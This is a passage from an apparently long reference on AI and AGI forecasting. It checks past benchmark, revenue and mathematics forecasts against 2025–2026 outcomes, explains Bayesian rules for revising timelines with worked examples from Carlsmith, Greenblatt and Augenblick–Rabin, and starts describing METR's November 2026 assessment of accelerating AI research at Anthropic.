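| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

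The starting scores make two of the forecasts look more ambitious than they were, because OpenAI's o3 model soon scored higher, with 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Only some respondents had seen o3's scores before they answered.

The largest miss was on Cybench, partly because many respondents wrongly expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, since that would bring more scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents were too optimistic. They argued that companies train their models specifically for this test and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is not sure why the score stopped near 81%.

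Some forecasters expected much more progress than the median respondent did. A few weeks before the end of 2025, Lifland judged that scores were below his forecasts on three of the five benchmarks and above them only on Cybench. Greenblatt had also thought a much larger jump in time horizons was plausible.

The errors were larger outside the benchmarks. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. Respondents overestimated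 public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

People with early and late AGI dates answered the same questions in the survey, so their accuracy can also be compared. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

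### Forecasts for 2026 that events overtook

Most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) were more cautious than AI Digest's respondents. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast higher scores on FrontierMath than most panelists expected, with 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. But he recounts that models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, his forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above the panel's average, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

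AI nearly reached the time horizons that a Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours, close to the median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters.

Todd traces his underestimates to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains at low scores. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts improved.

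Ajeya Cotra, who built Biological Anchors and now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, she forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. She added some hours in case the faster recent trend continued.

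By 5 March Cotra considered this much too conservative. She was persuaded by Claude Opus 4.6's record on the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She did not take METR's uncertain estimate of about 12 hours for the model literally. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

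She may have overcorrected. METR's November measurements put the best models at about 40 hours, near the top of her January range. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes about 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the latest rate. The comparison is rough because METR had added longer and different tasks by then, but it suggests that her January median was too low and her March guess was too high.

### Grading *AI 2027*

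Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario by giving each measurable prediction a pace. A pace of 100% means the quantity grew as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast. Their February 2026 figure of roughly 65% came from several ways of averaging over categories of predictions, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this a worse indicator.

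Some predictions were close. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, about four months later than the scenario predicted a company would reach that value. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted, with the best score going from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of to 85%. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the scenario began, so that measure started behind schedule.

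The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast counts as the original. Measured progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the group's April 2025 model, adjusted to the scenario's speed. The curve the group had displayed with the scenario contained an error, and measured progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

By August the group put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on the metrics and the averaging. Part of the rise may come from dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The group's largest quantitative error was in predicting public attention to AI. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, and the group conceded that this did not seem to have happened. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up much better.

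The scenario described a faster future than its authors' medians implied, so they expected reality to fall behind it, and a pace below 100% does not mean that their medians were too early. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. In April 2025 Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone. On these figures, his median may have been too late even though the scenario was too fast.

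### Superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and the public

Todd compared forecasts from early 2025 onwards with results up to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly expected it a little too soon. He suggests that people would have done well to listen to company leaders if they read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months".

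The ranking of superforecasters below experts agrees with the results of the 2022 tournament. The claim about company leaders is harder to check because they mostly make public remarks instead of answering a panel's questions with probabilities. Todd's conversion also lets a predicted wait of six months become 18. Tripling the wait matters little when a leader is talking about next spring, but it would turn a five-year prediction into a range of five to fifteen years, which covers most of the disagreement about AGI dates.

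Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be scored. The company describes such AI as roughly a match for Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* used a more precise definition and put the chance at about 6%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that, from the start, the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell well short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. By Todd's scoring, events since then have fallen between the panel's forecasts and the leaders' views.

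Forecasts of AI's wider effects were more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecast was almost a third too low, but the result was within the range Todd had given. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

Revenue is again the exception, having grown faster than most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 could turn out too high, and he says it is the only one of his forecasts that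 might.

AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 specific milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged their forecasts "just right" overall, though it acknowledges that deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective. That review predates the results of 2025 and 2026. The recent underestimates therefore reflect a period of fast progress, and forecasters could start to overestimate if progress slows.

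### A proof that researchers expected around 2054

Forecasts about mathematics missed by more years than any others. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

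AI solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, and a computer has checked every step. A week later, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed both results among the long-standing problems resolved that year with substantial help from AI. Alpöge guided much of the work, so a strict reader of the survey question could say that a person and an AI solved this problem together, but LEAP's wording covers the result either way.

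The researchers' median date was almost thirty years away, but the first of these results came in less than two. The error in a probability forecast depends on the chance it gave to what happened, not on the gap in years. A researcher who thought a solution was equally likely every year, with a 50% chance by 2054, would have given about a 4% chance to one by the end of November 2026. This is a serious miss, but similar in size to the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gold medal.

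In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody can date. They argued that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning results that take a known amount of work, such as an engineering project. People are bad at predicting insight, and mathematicians seldom try. On this view, the error in 2024 was more in assuming that the question had a reliable median than in choosing 2054. The same problem affects AGI forecasts if AGI still requires new ideas.

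The proof also came before HLMI, which is not the order researchers had expected. Those surveyed in 2023 had forecast a solution to a famous mathematical problem in 2050 and HLMI in 2047, so they expected machines to start solving such problems at about the time they could do every human task. One explanation is that HLMI is much nearer than 2047. Another is that mathematics is easier for AI, compared with other work, than researchers thought, because a computer can check a proof and a company can train its models on the result. If the second explanation is right, the date for HLMI need not move much.

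The first explanation also has some support. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and many people who forecast late AGI dates have relied on some version of that gap. The gap turned out to be small in mathematics. It is still unknown whether it is also small in fields where nobody can check an answer by computer.

### From beaten forecasts to AGI dates

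Recent errors in benchmark forecasts are a reason to correct AGI dates by the same amount only if the AGI dates depended on those forecasts. If panelists thought that FrontierMath would take until 2030 and it took until 2026, perhaps their AGI date of 2050 should also be much earlier, but not if they reached that date without relying on the FrontierMath forecast.

Two panelists could both forecast AGI in 2050 for different reasons. The first might expect AI to master hard mathematics by about 2035 and allow fifteen more years for everything else. The second might expect it to master mathematics by 2027 but everything else to take over twenty years. The results of 2026 would give the first panelist a strong reason to choose an earlier date and the second almost none. A survey that collects only the final date would not show this difference.

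The scoring exercises provide some evidence that the second kind of forecaster exists. In the AI Digest survey, people with early and late HLMI dates predicted benchmarks about equally well. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risks. Those views were about catastrophe, not AGI dates, but the finding suggests that success at short-range forecasts may be weak evidence of success at long-range ones.

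There is also direct evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compared time horizons from benchmarks and forecasts with records of the tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give to AI. At 80% success, the horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 114 times as long as Google's. So although the scenario was roughly on schedule when measured by METR's tasks, it was far too fast for everyday research work. In fairness, *AI 2027* was forecasting METR's measure, but its key milestone, replacing a company's engineers, concerns everyday work.

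How far this gap pushes back the date depends on whether it is growing. The 33-fold gap between OpenAI's data and the horizons inferred from current benchmark scores is about five doublings. If horizons at work double every four months, as they do on benchmarks, they will stay about 20 months behind, which does little to support a forecast of AGI in 2050. If they grow more slowly, the delay will keep getting longer. Naam argues that this happened between June and October 2026, but four months of data from one company is a short record for such an important claim.

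AI revenue suggests that progress extends beyond benchmarks, because customers pay for usefulness, and they paid much more than even the optimistic respondents to the AI Digest survey expected. GDP and employment figures don't settle the question, because even people who forecast early AGI had predicted no visible effect by 2026. In March 2025, for example, Todd wrote that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

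Large economic effects could also lag far behind AI's abilities. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already under way but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, with 4–5% as their baseline. If they are right, a forecaster who defines the milestone by economic growth, as Cotra did for transformative AI, could be correct to give a late date even if AI improves on every benchmark faster than forecast.

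One forecast from the 2022 tournament was about AGI and will eventually be scored. The experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is too little to show whose judgement was better.

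## How new evidence should change a forecast

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how far a new result should move their AGI dates, if they can estimate how likely that result was in each future they consider possible. Most short-range forecasts of AI since 2022 have been too low, but forecasters can't tell from that alone how far to move their dates. Bayes' rule also limits how a rational forecaster's dates can change over time, so other people can check a series of revisions against those limits long before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

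### Bayes' rule with two possible worlds

For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall chance of seeing it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to a fast world, where the expected date of AGI is 2030, and a 50% chance to a slow world, where it is 2045. The forecaster's overall expected date is the average of the two, 2037.5. A new model is about to take a test. It has a 60% chance of passing in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow one, so the overall chance of a pass is 45%.

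| | Chance | Probability of the fast world | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 50% | 2037.5 |
| The model passes | 45% | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 67% | 2035 |
| The model fails | 55% | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.55 = 36% | About 2039.5 |

A pass moves the date two and a half years earlier, to 2035, and a fail moves it about two years later, to 2039.5. Because a fail is more likely, the two changes cancel on average, and the expected date stays at about 2037.5 (0.45 × 2035 + 0.55 × 2039.5).

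They cancel out no matter what numbers the forecaster chooses. P(H | E) × P(E) is the probability that H and E are both true, and P(H | not E) × P(not E) is the probability that H is true and E is not. These cover every way H can be true, so they add up to P(H). LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on a forum where many AI forecasters write, explains that the principle applies to the size of an update as well as its direction. A high chance of weak evidence on one side has to balance a low chance of strong evidence on the other. A forecaster who would move the date earlier after a pass but leave it unchanged after a fail is making a mistake.

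The size of the update depends on how much more likely the result was in one world than in the other. Here a pass is twice as likely in the fast world, so it doubles the odds of that world from 1:1 to 2:1. If the model had a 90% chance of passing in both worlds, a pass would not change the forecast date, however impressive it looked.

### Expected dates, medians and passing time

A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by 2035, is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. The same is true of the expected date, but not necessarily of the median date, which forecasters usually publish.

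If the forecaster had started with 40% on the fast world and 60% on the slow one, the median would have been 2045. A pass would raise the fast world to 57% and move the median to 2030, while a fail would leave the median at 2045. The forecaster would therefore know in advance that the median could only move earlier. If the forecaster had started with 60% on the fast world, the median could only move later. The effect is unusually large here because there are only two possible dates, but medians can drift in smoother distributions too.

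The median of an AGI forecast should move later on average. When AGI arrives, the median ends up at the actual date, which on average equals the forecast's mean, and a long right tail puts the mean later than the median. For example, the five-year distribution at the start of this reference has a median of 2035 and a mean of 2041, so its median should end up about six years later on average. An earlier final date (45%) is slightly more likely than a later one (40%), but the possible shifts later are larger. Most published medians since 2016 have moved earlier, so this drift can't explain those changes.

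Forecast dates also move later as time passes without AGI. When a year ends without it, the forecaster divides each later year's probability by one minus the probability assigned to the year that ended. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) applies the same formula to people deciding how long to pursue a goal that may never pay off. In that model, the probability of "never" also grows.

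In the five-year distribution, the expected date moves from 2041 to 2047 if 2028 passes without AGI. The forecaster can rationally predict this delay with 70% confidence, because there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives in 2028, more than 13 years before the expected date. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year will say "20 years away" every year until it arrives. These forecasts are consistent, but the forecaster has to assume that each year's research gives no information about the chance of AGI in the next.

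### Long runs of shortening

Suppose the model in the two-world example takes five independent tests with the same chances and passes all of them. The expected date moves from 2037.5 to 2035, 2033, 2031.7, 2030.9 and finally 2030.5. A rational forecaster has about a 4% chance of seeing all five passes. The steps get smaller because each pass leaves less doubt about which world this is, so five equal steps would be harder to explain this way.

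Long runs of revisions in the same direction can also be likely. A forecaster might see a 10% chance each year that AI progress stalls, which would move the expected date nine years later, while a year without a stall would move it one year earlier. The expected change is zero, since 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9, but the chance that the date moves earlier ten years in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Many people who forecast late AGI dates did expect progress to stall, so their dates could have moved earlier for years without any error in their reasoning. The chance of thirty such years in a row is only 4%, so a run that long would make it more plausible that they had overestimated the risk of a stall.

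This forecaster can foresee that next year's date will *probably* be earlier than today's. But nobody can rationally expect it to be earlier *on average*, because anyone who does should move today's date earlier by the expected difference.

Many forecasters repeatedly shortening their dates may be little more evidence of bias than one forecaster doing so, if they all share the same evidence. If 100 people hold the beliefs in the two-world example and watch the same test, there is a 45% chance that they all shorten their dates. If each watched a separate, independent test, that chance would be practically zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that several "independent methods" now give earlier dates, but it attributes the movement to growth in computation and capital and to benchmark progress. Earlier dates from surveys, markets and models that all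 respond to the same trends are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

If forecasters shorten their timelines at the same time because they saw the same evidence, the shift is weaker proof that they were biased. Their agreement is also weaker proof that the new, earlier dates are right.

### Carlsmith on predictable updating

Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, noticed that many people became more worried about AI whenever a better model came out. That makes sense if the model surprised them. But in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) he argues that people who had expected the model should already have been worried.

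In his example, someone thinks a future GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. There is then an 80% chance that their estimate will rise by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, so the expected change is zero. It would be a mistake to say 10% today because GPT-6 still feels abstract, when they will probably say 50% once they see it.

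Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that if such AI arrived, he would be about 92% confident of a good outcome. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

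His argument also applies to dates. Say a forecaster's expected date for AGI is 2050. The forecaster is 90% sure that AI will complete month-long software projects by 2028, and would move the date to 2040 if it did. The 2050 date is right only if the forecaster would move it to 2140 if AI did not complete such projects by then. If the forecaster would move it only to 2060, today's date should be 2042.

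Deferring to one's future reaction may not always be right. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane takes off, but shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Likewise, forecasters who know that product launches excite them may do better to discount the excitement. Carlsmith calls when to defer a matter of judgement, and he generally trusts his later self, who will have more data.

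He also derives a limit on how far forecasters should expect their beliefs to move. A rational forecaster should put the chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold at no more than 1/x, because otherwise its average future value would exceed its present one. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance should see at most a 20% chance of ever raising that to 50%.

The limit implies a rule about medians. A forecaster's median moves to a given year or earlier only if their probability of arrival by that year reaches 50%. The chance that this ever happens is therefore at most twice their current probability of arrival by that year. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, without assuming that it arrives this century. An expert with that forecast should have given at most about a 40% chance that their median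 would ever move to 2039 or earlier. A shift of more than a decade in a median can therefore be fairly ordinary.

People should also usually expect new evidence to move them towards the outcome they already think more likely. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance should think there is a 90% chance that this figure will end at zero, and should be suspicious if it keeps rising. But Carlsmith describes exceptions, including one from Katja Grace. A boat has an 80% chance of approaching a waterfall, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. They will probably see no sign marking the river as safe, which will raise their estimate of that risk to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

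### Greenblatt's revisions of August 2025 and April 2026

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts illustrate these rules. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to 15% and 45% because the very large jump in time horizons that he had thought "pretty plausible" had not happened.

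He thought full automation by the start of 2029 probably required AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He gave a 25% chance of meeting that deadline, because time horizons would have to double every 96 days and he expected them to take about 170. Even then, he thought automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and the rest of AI research perhaps three to eighteen months after that. The missing jump had mainly removed the fastest routes, so the 2029 figure fell by ten points and the 2033 figure by only five.

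Progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the long-run trend, which made Greenblatt more confident that fast growth would continue. This alone would have raised his figure for 2033, but he thought the missing jump mattered more.

The fall from 25% to 15% cut the odds of early automation roughly in half. That was justified if a year without a jump was about half as likely if early automation was coming as if it was not. Conservation of expected evidence also requires that a jump would have raised his forecast enough to balance the fall, with each change weighted by its probability. The table treats the year as a single test with two outcomes, a jump or no jump.

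| Chance of a jump, as seen beforehand | Forecast for the start of 2029 if the jump had come |
|---|---|
| 12% | 98% |
| 25% | 55% |
| 50% | 35% |

The absence of a jump could justify Greenblatt's ten-point cut only if he had thought a jump at least about 12% likely. Below that, even raising his forecast to 100% after a jump would not have balanced the cut. If he had thought a jump 25% likely, the cut looks reasonable provided he would have raised his forecast to 55% after one.

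One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. If so, a modest GPT-5 was fairly likely even if automation was coming early, and it was weaker evidence about the date. The 25% row fits a 55% chance of a jump in worlds with early automation and a 15% chance in the others. If the 55% is lowered to 35%, a year without a jump reduces the forecast to 20% instead of 15%. But Greenblatt also had evidence from other models, which had already disappointed him that year. GPT-5 itself fell only a little short of his forecast. Shortly before its release he had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes, and the result was 2 hours 17 minutes. A reader of Greenblatt's post had a broader worry, that so many forecasters rely on METR's single data set.

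By April 2026 he had reversed course. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he gave full automation about a 26% chance by the end of 2028, the same deadline as before. He gave 30% for a weaker milestone, where a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Comparing that 30% with the old 15% would overstate the change because the 30% is for the weaker milestone.

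Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, and now thought they were about twenty times as long. But he saw AI's judgement improving more slowly than its other skills. Early in 2026, Cotra also found that her forecasts had been too cautious. She was reacting to some of the same models, so her surprise adds little independent support to his.

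Returning to almost the same figure after fifteen months doesn't show that the August revision was wrong. By Carlsmith's limit, a fall from 25% to 15% can have up to an 88% chance of happening, because the chance of *no* automation rises only from 75% to 85%. A rise from 15% to 26% can have up to a 58% chance. A rational forecaster could therefore have up to a 51% chance of making both moves. Repeated swings would be more suspicious. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational forecaster should have less than a 0.5% chance of making ten round trips between 20% and 30%.

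Greenblatt admits that his figures are unstable. In the week before he published the April forecast, he shifted towards later dates just from thinking about it more.

### Testing whether beliefs move too much

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a more general test, which doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define two quantities for p, the probability that someone gives to an event:

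movement = the sum of (new p − old p)² over all revisions

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest when the forecast is 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so a rational forecaster who keeps changing the forecast should, on average, become more certain of the answer.

In the two-world example, the forecaster starts at 50% on the fast world.

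| Result | Chance | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes | 45% | 0.028 | 0.250 − 0.222 = 0.028 |
| The model fails | 55% | 0.019 | 0.250 − 0.231 = 0.019 |
| Weighted average | | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The averages match, as they should, but the figures in each row also match, which shows a weakness in the test. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1) × (p − new p), which is always zero when p is 50%. A forecaster who jumped from 50% to 90% whatever the result would therefore also pass, with movement and reduction both equal to 0.16.

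A second test, taken after the model has passed the first, can reveal an error because the forecaster now starts at 67%. A pass should raise the forecast to 80% and a fail should lower it to 53%. The two results are equally likely, so movement and reduction in uncertainty both average 0.018. If the forecaster overreacts and treats one result as two identical ones, the forecast goes to 89% or 40%. Movement then averages 0.062, about 15% more than the average reduction in uncertainty of 0.053.

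Augenblick and Rabin found a similar excess in practice. Over three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. The same people tended to change their forecasts too much on question after question. On the betting exchange Betfair, the movement in prices was close to the fall in uncertainty once the economists removed rapid price changes that looked like noise.

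In experiments reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AGI forecasters do the same, they may change their dates too much after routine model releases and too little after breakthroughs.

### What a test of AGI forecasts would need

No published study seems to have applied the movement test to AGI forecasts, though researchers have used it and similar tests on other subjects. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies it to the beliefs of AI agents, and *Martingale Score* (2025) looks for entrenched beliefs in language models that answer forecasting questions. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proposes checking whether a rise in a Metaculus forecast on one day predicts another rise the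 next.

A test of whether AGI forecasts change rationally would need repeated probabilities for a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030 under one definition. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected dates, however erratic, can be common for a rational forecaster, because a small chance of an extremely distant date could balance almost any movement. The test can use expected dates only if the forecaster also publishes the variance, which measures the spread of the forecast. If the forecaster is rational, the squared changes in the expected date should then add up, on average, to the fall in variance. A standard deviation of 15 years gives a variance of 225, enough for nine revisions of five years each before AGI arrives. Revisions of a few years therefore do not show that a forecaster this uncertain is irrational.

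The test also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when total movement is at least 3. Greenblatt's two revisions, from 25% to 15% and then to 26%, have a total movement of 0.022, so reaching 3 would take about 136 series like his. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* collects repeated forecasts by the same people, but many of its entries are dates rather than probabilities.

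LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 comes closer. The 264 people who answered it twice spread their probability over a fixed set of levels, and the movement test still works if researchers add up movement and uncertainty over all the levels. But the standard version of the test assumes independent series, and these people all followed the same nine months of AI news, so adding more panelists wouldn't solve the problem. Asking about many different subjects would help, but it would measure how people forecast in general rather than how they forecast AGI.

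Random changes in people's answers make beliefs appear to move too much. If an answer varies randomly by about five percentage points, this adds 0.005 to the movement measured at each revision, nearly half the average movement per revision in Greenblatt's series. Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random changes may deserve to count as irrational if they reflect what the person really believes at the time.

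Even with enough data, the movement test is bad at detecting steady drift in one direction, which is what people most commonly suspect of AGI forecasters' dates. Suppose someone raises the probability of AGI by 2030 from 10% to 90% in steps of five points. Total movement is only 0.04, and uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start, so the test detects almost no problem. Carlsmith's limit is more revealing, because a rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most an 11% chance of ever reaching 90%.

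### Saying in advance what would change the date

Since tests on past revisions are so weak, forecasters can do more by committing in advance to how they would revise. They can name a result and a deadline, give the result a probability, and write down the dates they would adopt if it did and didn't happen. If the probability-weighted average of those two dates differs from their current expected date, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Writing down both outcomes also makes it harder to count good results and forget bad ones, as critics said happened in the revisions of November 2026.

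In April 2026, after Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, Greenblatt considered how a gain that large would change his forecast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he first defined a fourfold gain as one as valuable as having every employee work four times as fast without AI. He thought a gain of this size very unlikely and estimated the true figure at about 1.55. If he became convinced that it was 4, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

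He should therefore move his date later, by a smaller amount, if the fourfold figure is ruled out. If he gave it a 5% chance, the change should be about seven weeks. This is approximate because he gave medians, and the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to exactly zero only for expected dates. He did expect some people at Anthropic to lengthen their timelines if the gain turned out to be much smaller than they believed.

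Advance commitments can't cover every revision, because some come from finding a mistake in a model, like the coding error that made the *AI 2027* timelines too short. Forecasters can still allow for mistakes if they know whether these are likely to make the forecast too early or too late, as Lifland did in April 2025 when he set his own median later than his model's. Carlsmith adds that people shouldn't keep an old figure just to appear consistent. If it was simply wrong, he recommends saying "oops" and changing it at once, even if the old forecast implied that such a large change was nearly impossible.

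## The METR report of November 2026 and the forecasts it moved

On 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had in 2024 and most of 2025. Five days later the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would choose over its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier, and some critics thought all of them had moved too far. METR had estimated a rate of progress, and forecasters needed several further steps to get a date from it.

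### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal data than outsiders normally see. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied figures on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

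METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on these tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. News reports tended to leave out this restriction. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

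The main public evidence is a graph of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide. The public data aren't enough to tell which is right.

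The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change in pace. Including the unreleased models makes that interpretation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew the graph with both a one-off jump at Mythos and, after it, a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one, and found that this matched the data quite well. Separating the jump from the trend matters more for forecasts than for describing the past, because anyone who extends METR's steeper line into 2027 assumes that whatever produced the jump will keep happening. dprkay guesses that progress is now about double the old pace but was closer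 to 1.5 times for much of 2026, and that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

### What Anthropic redacted

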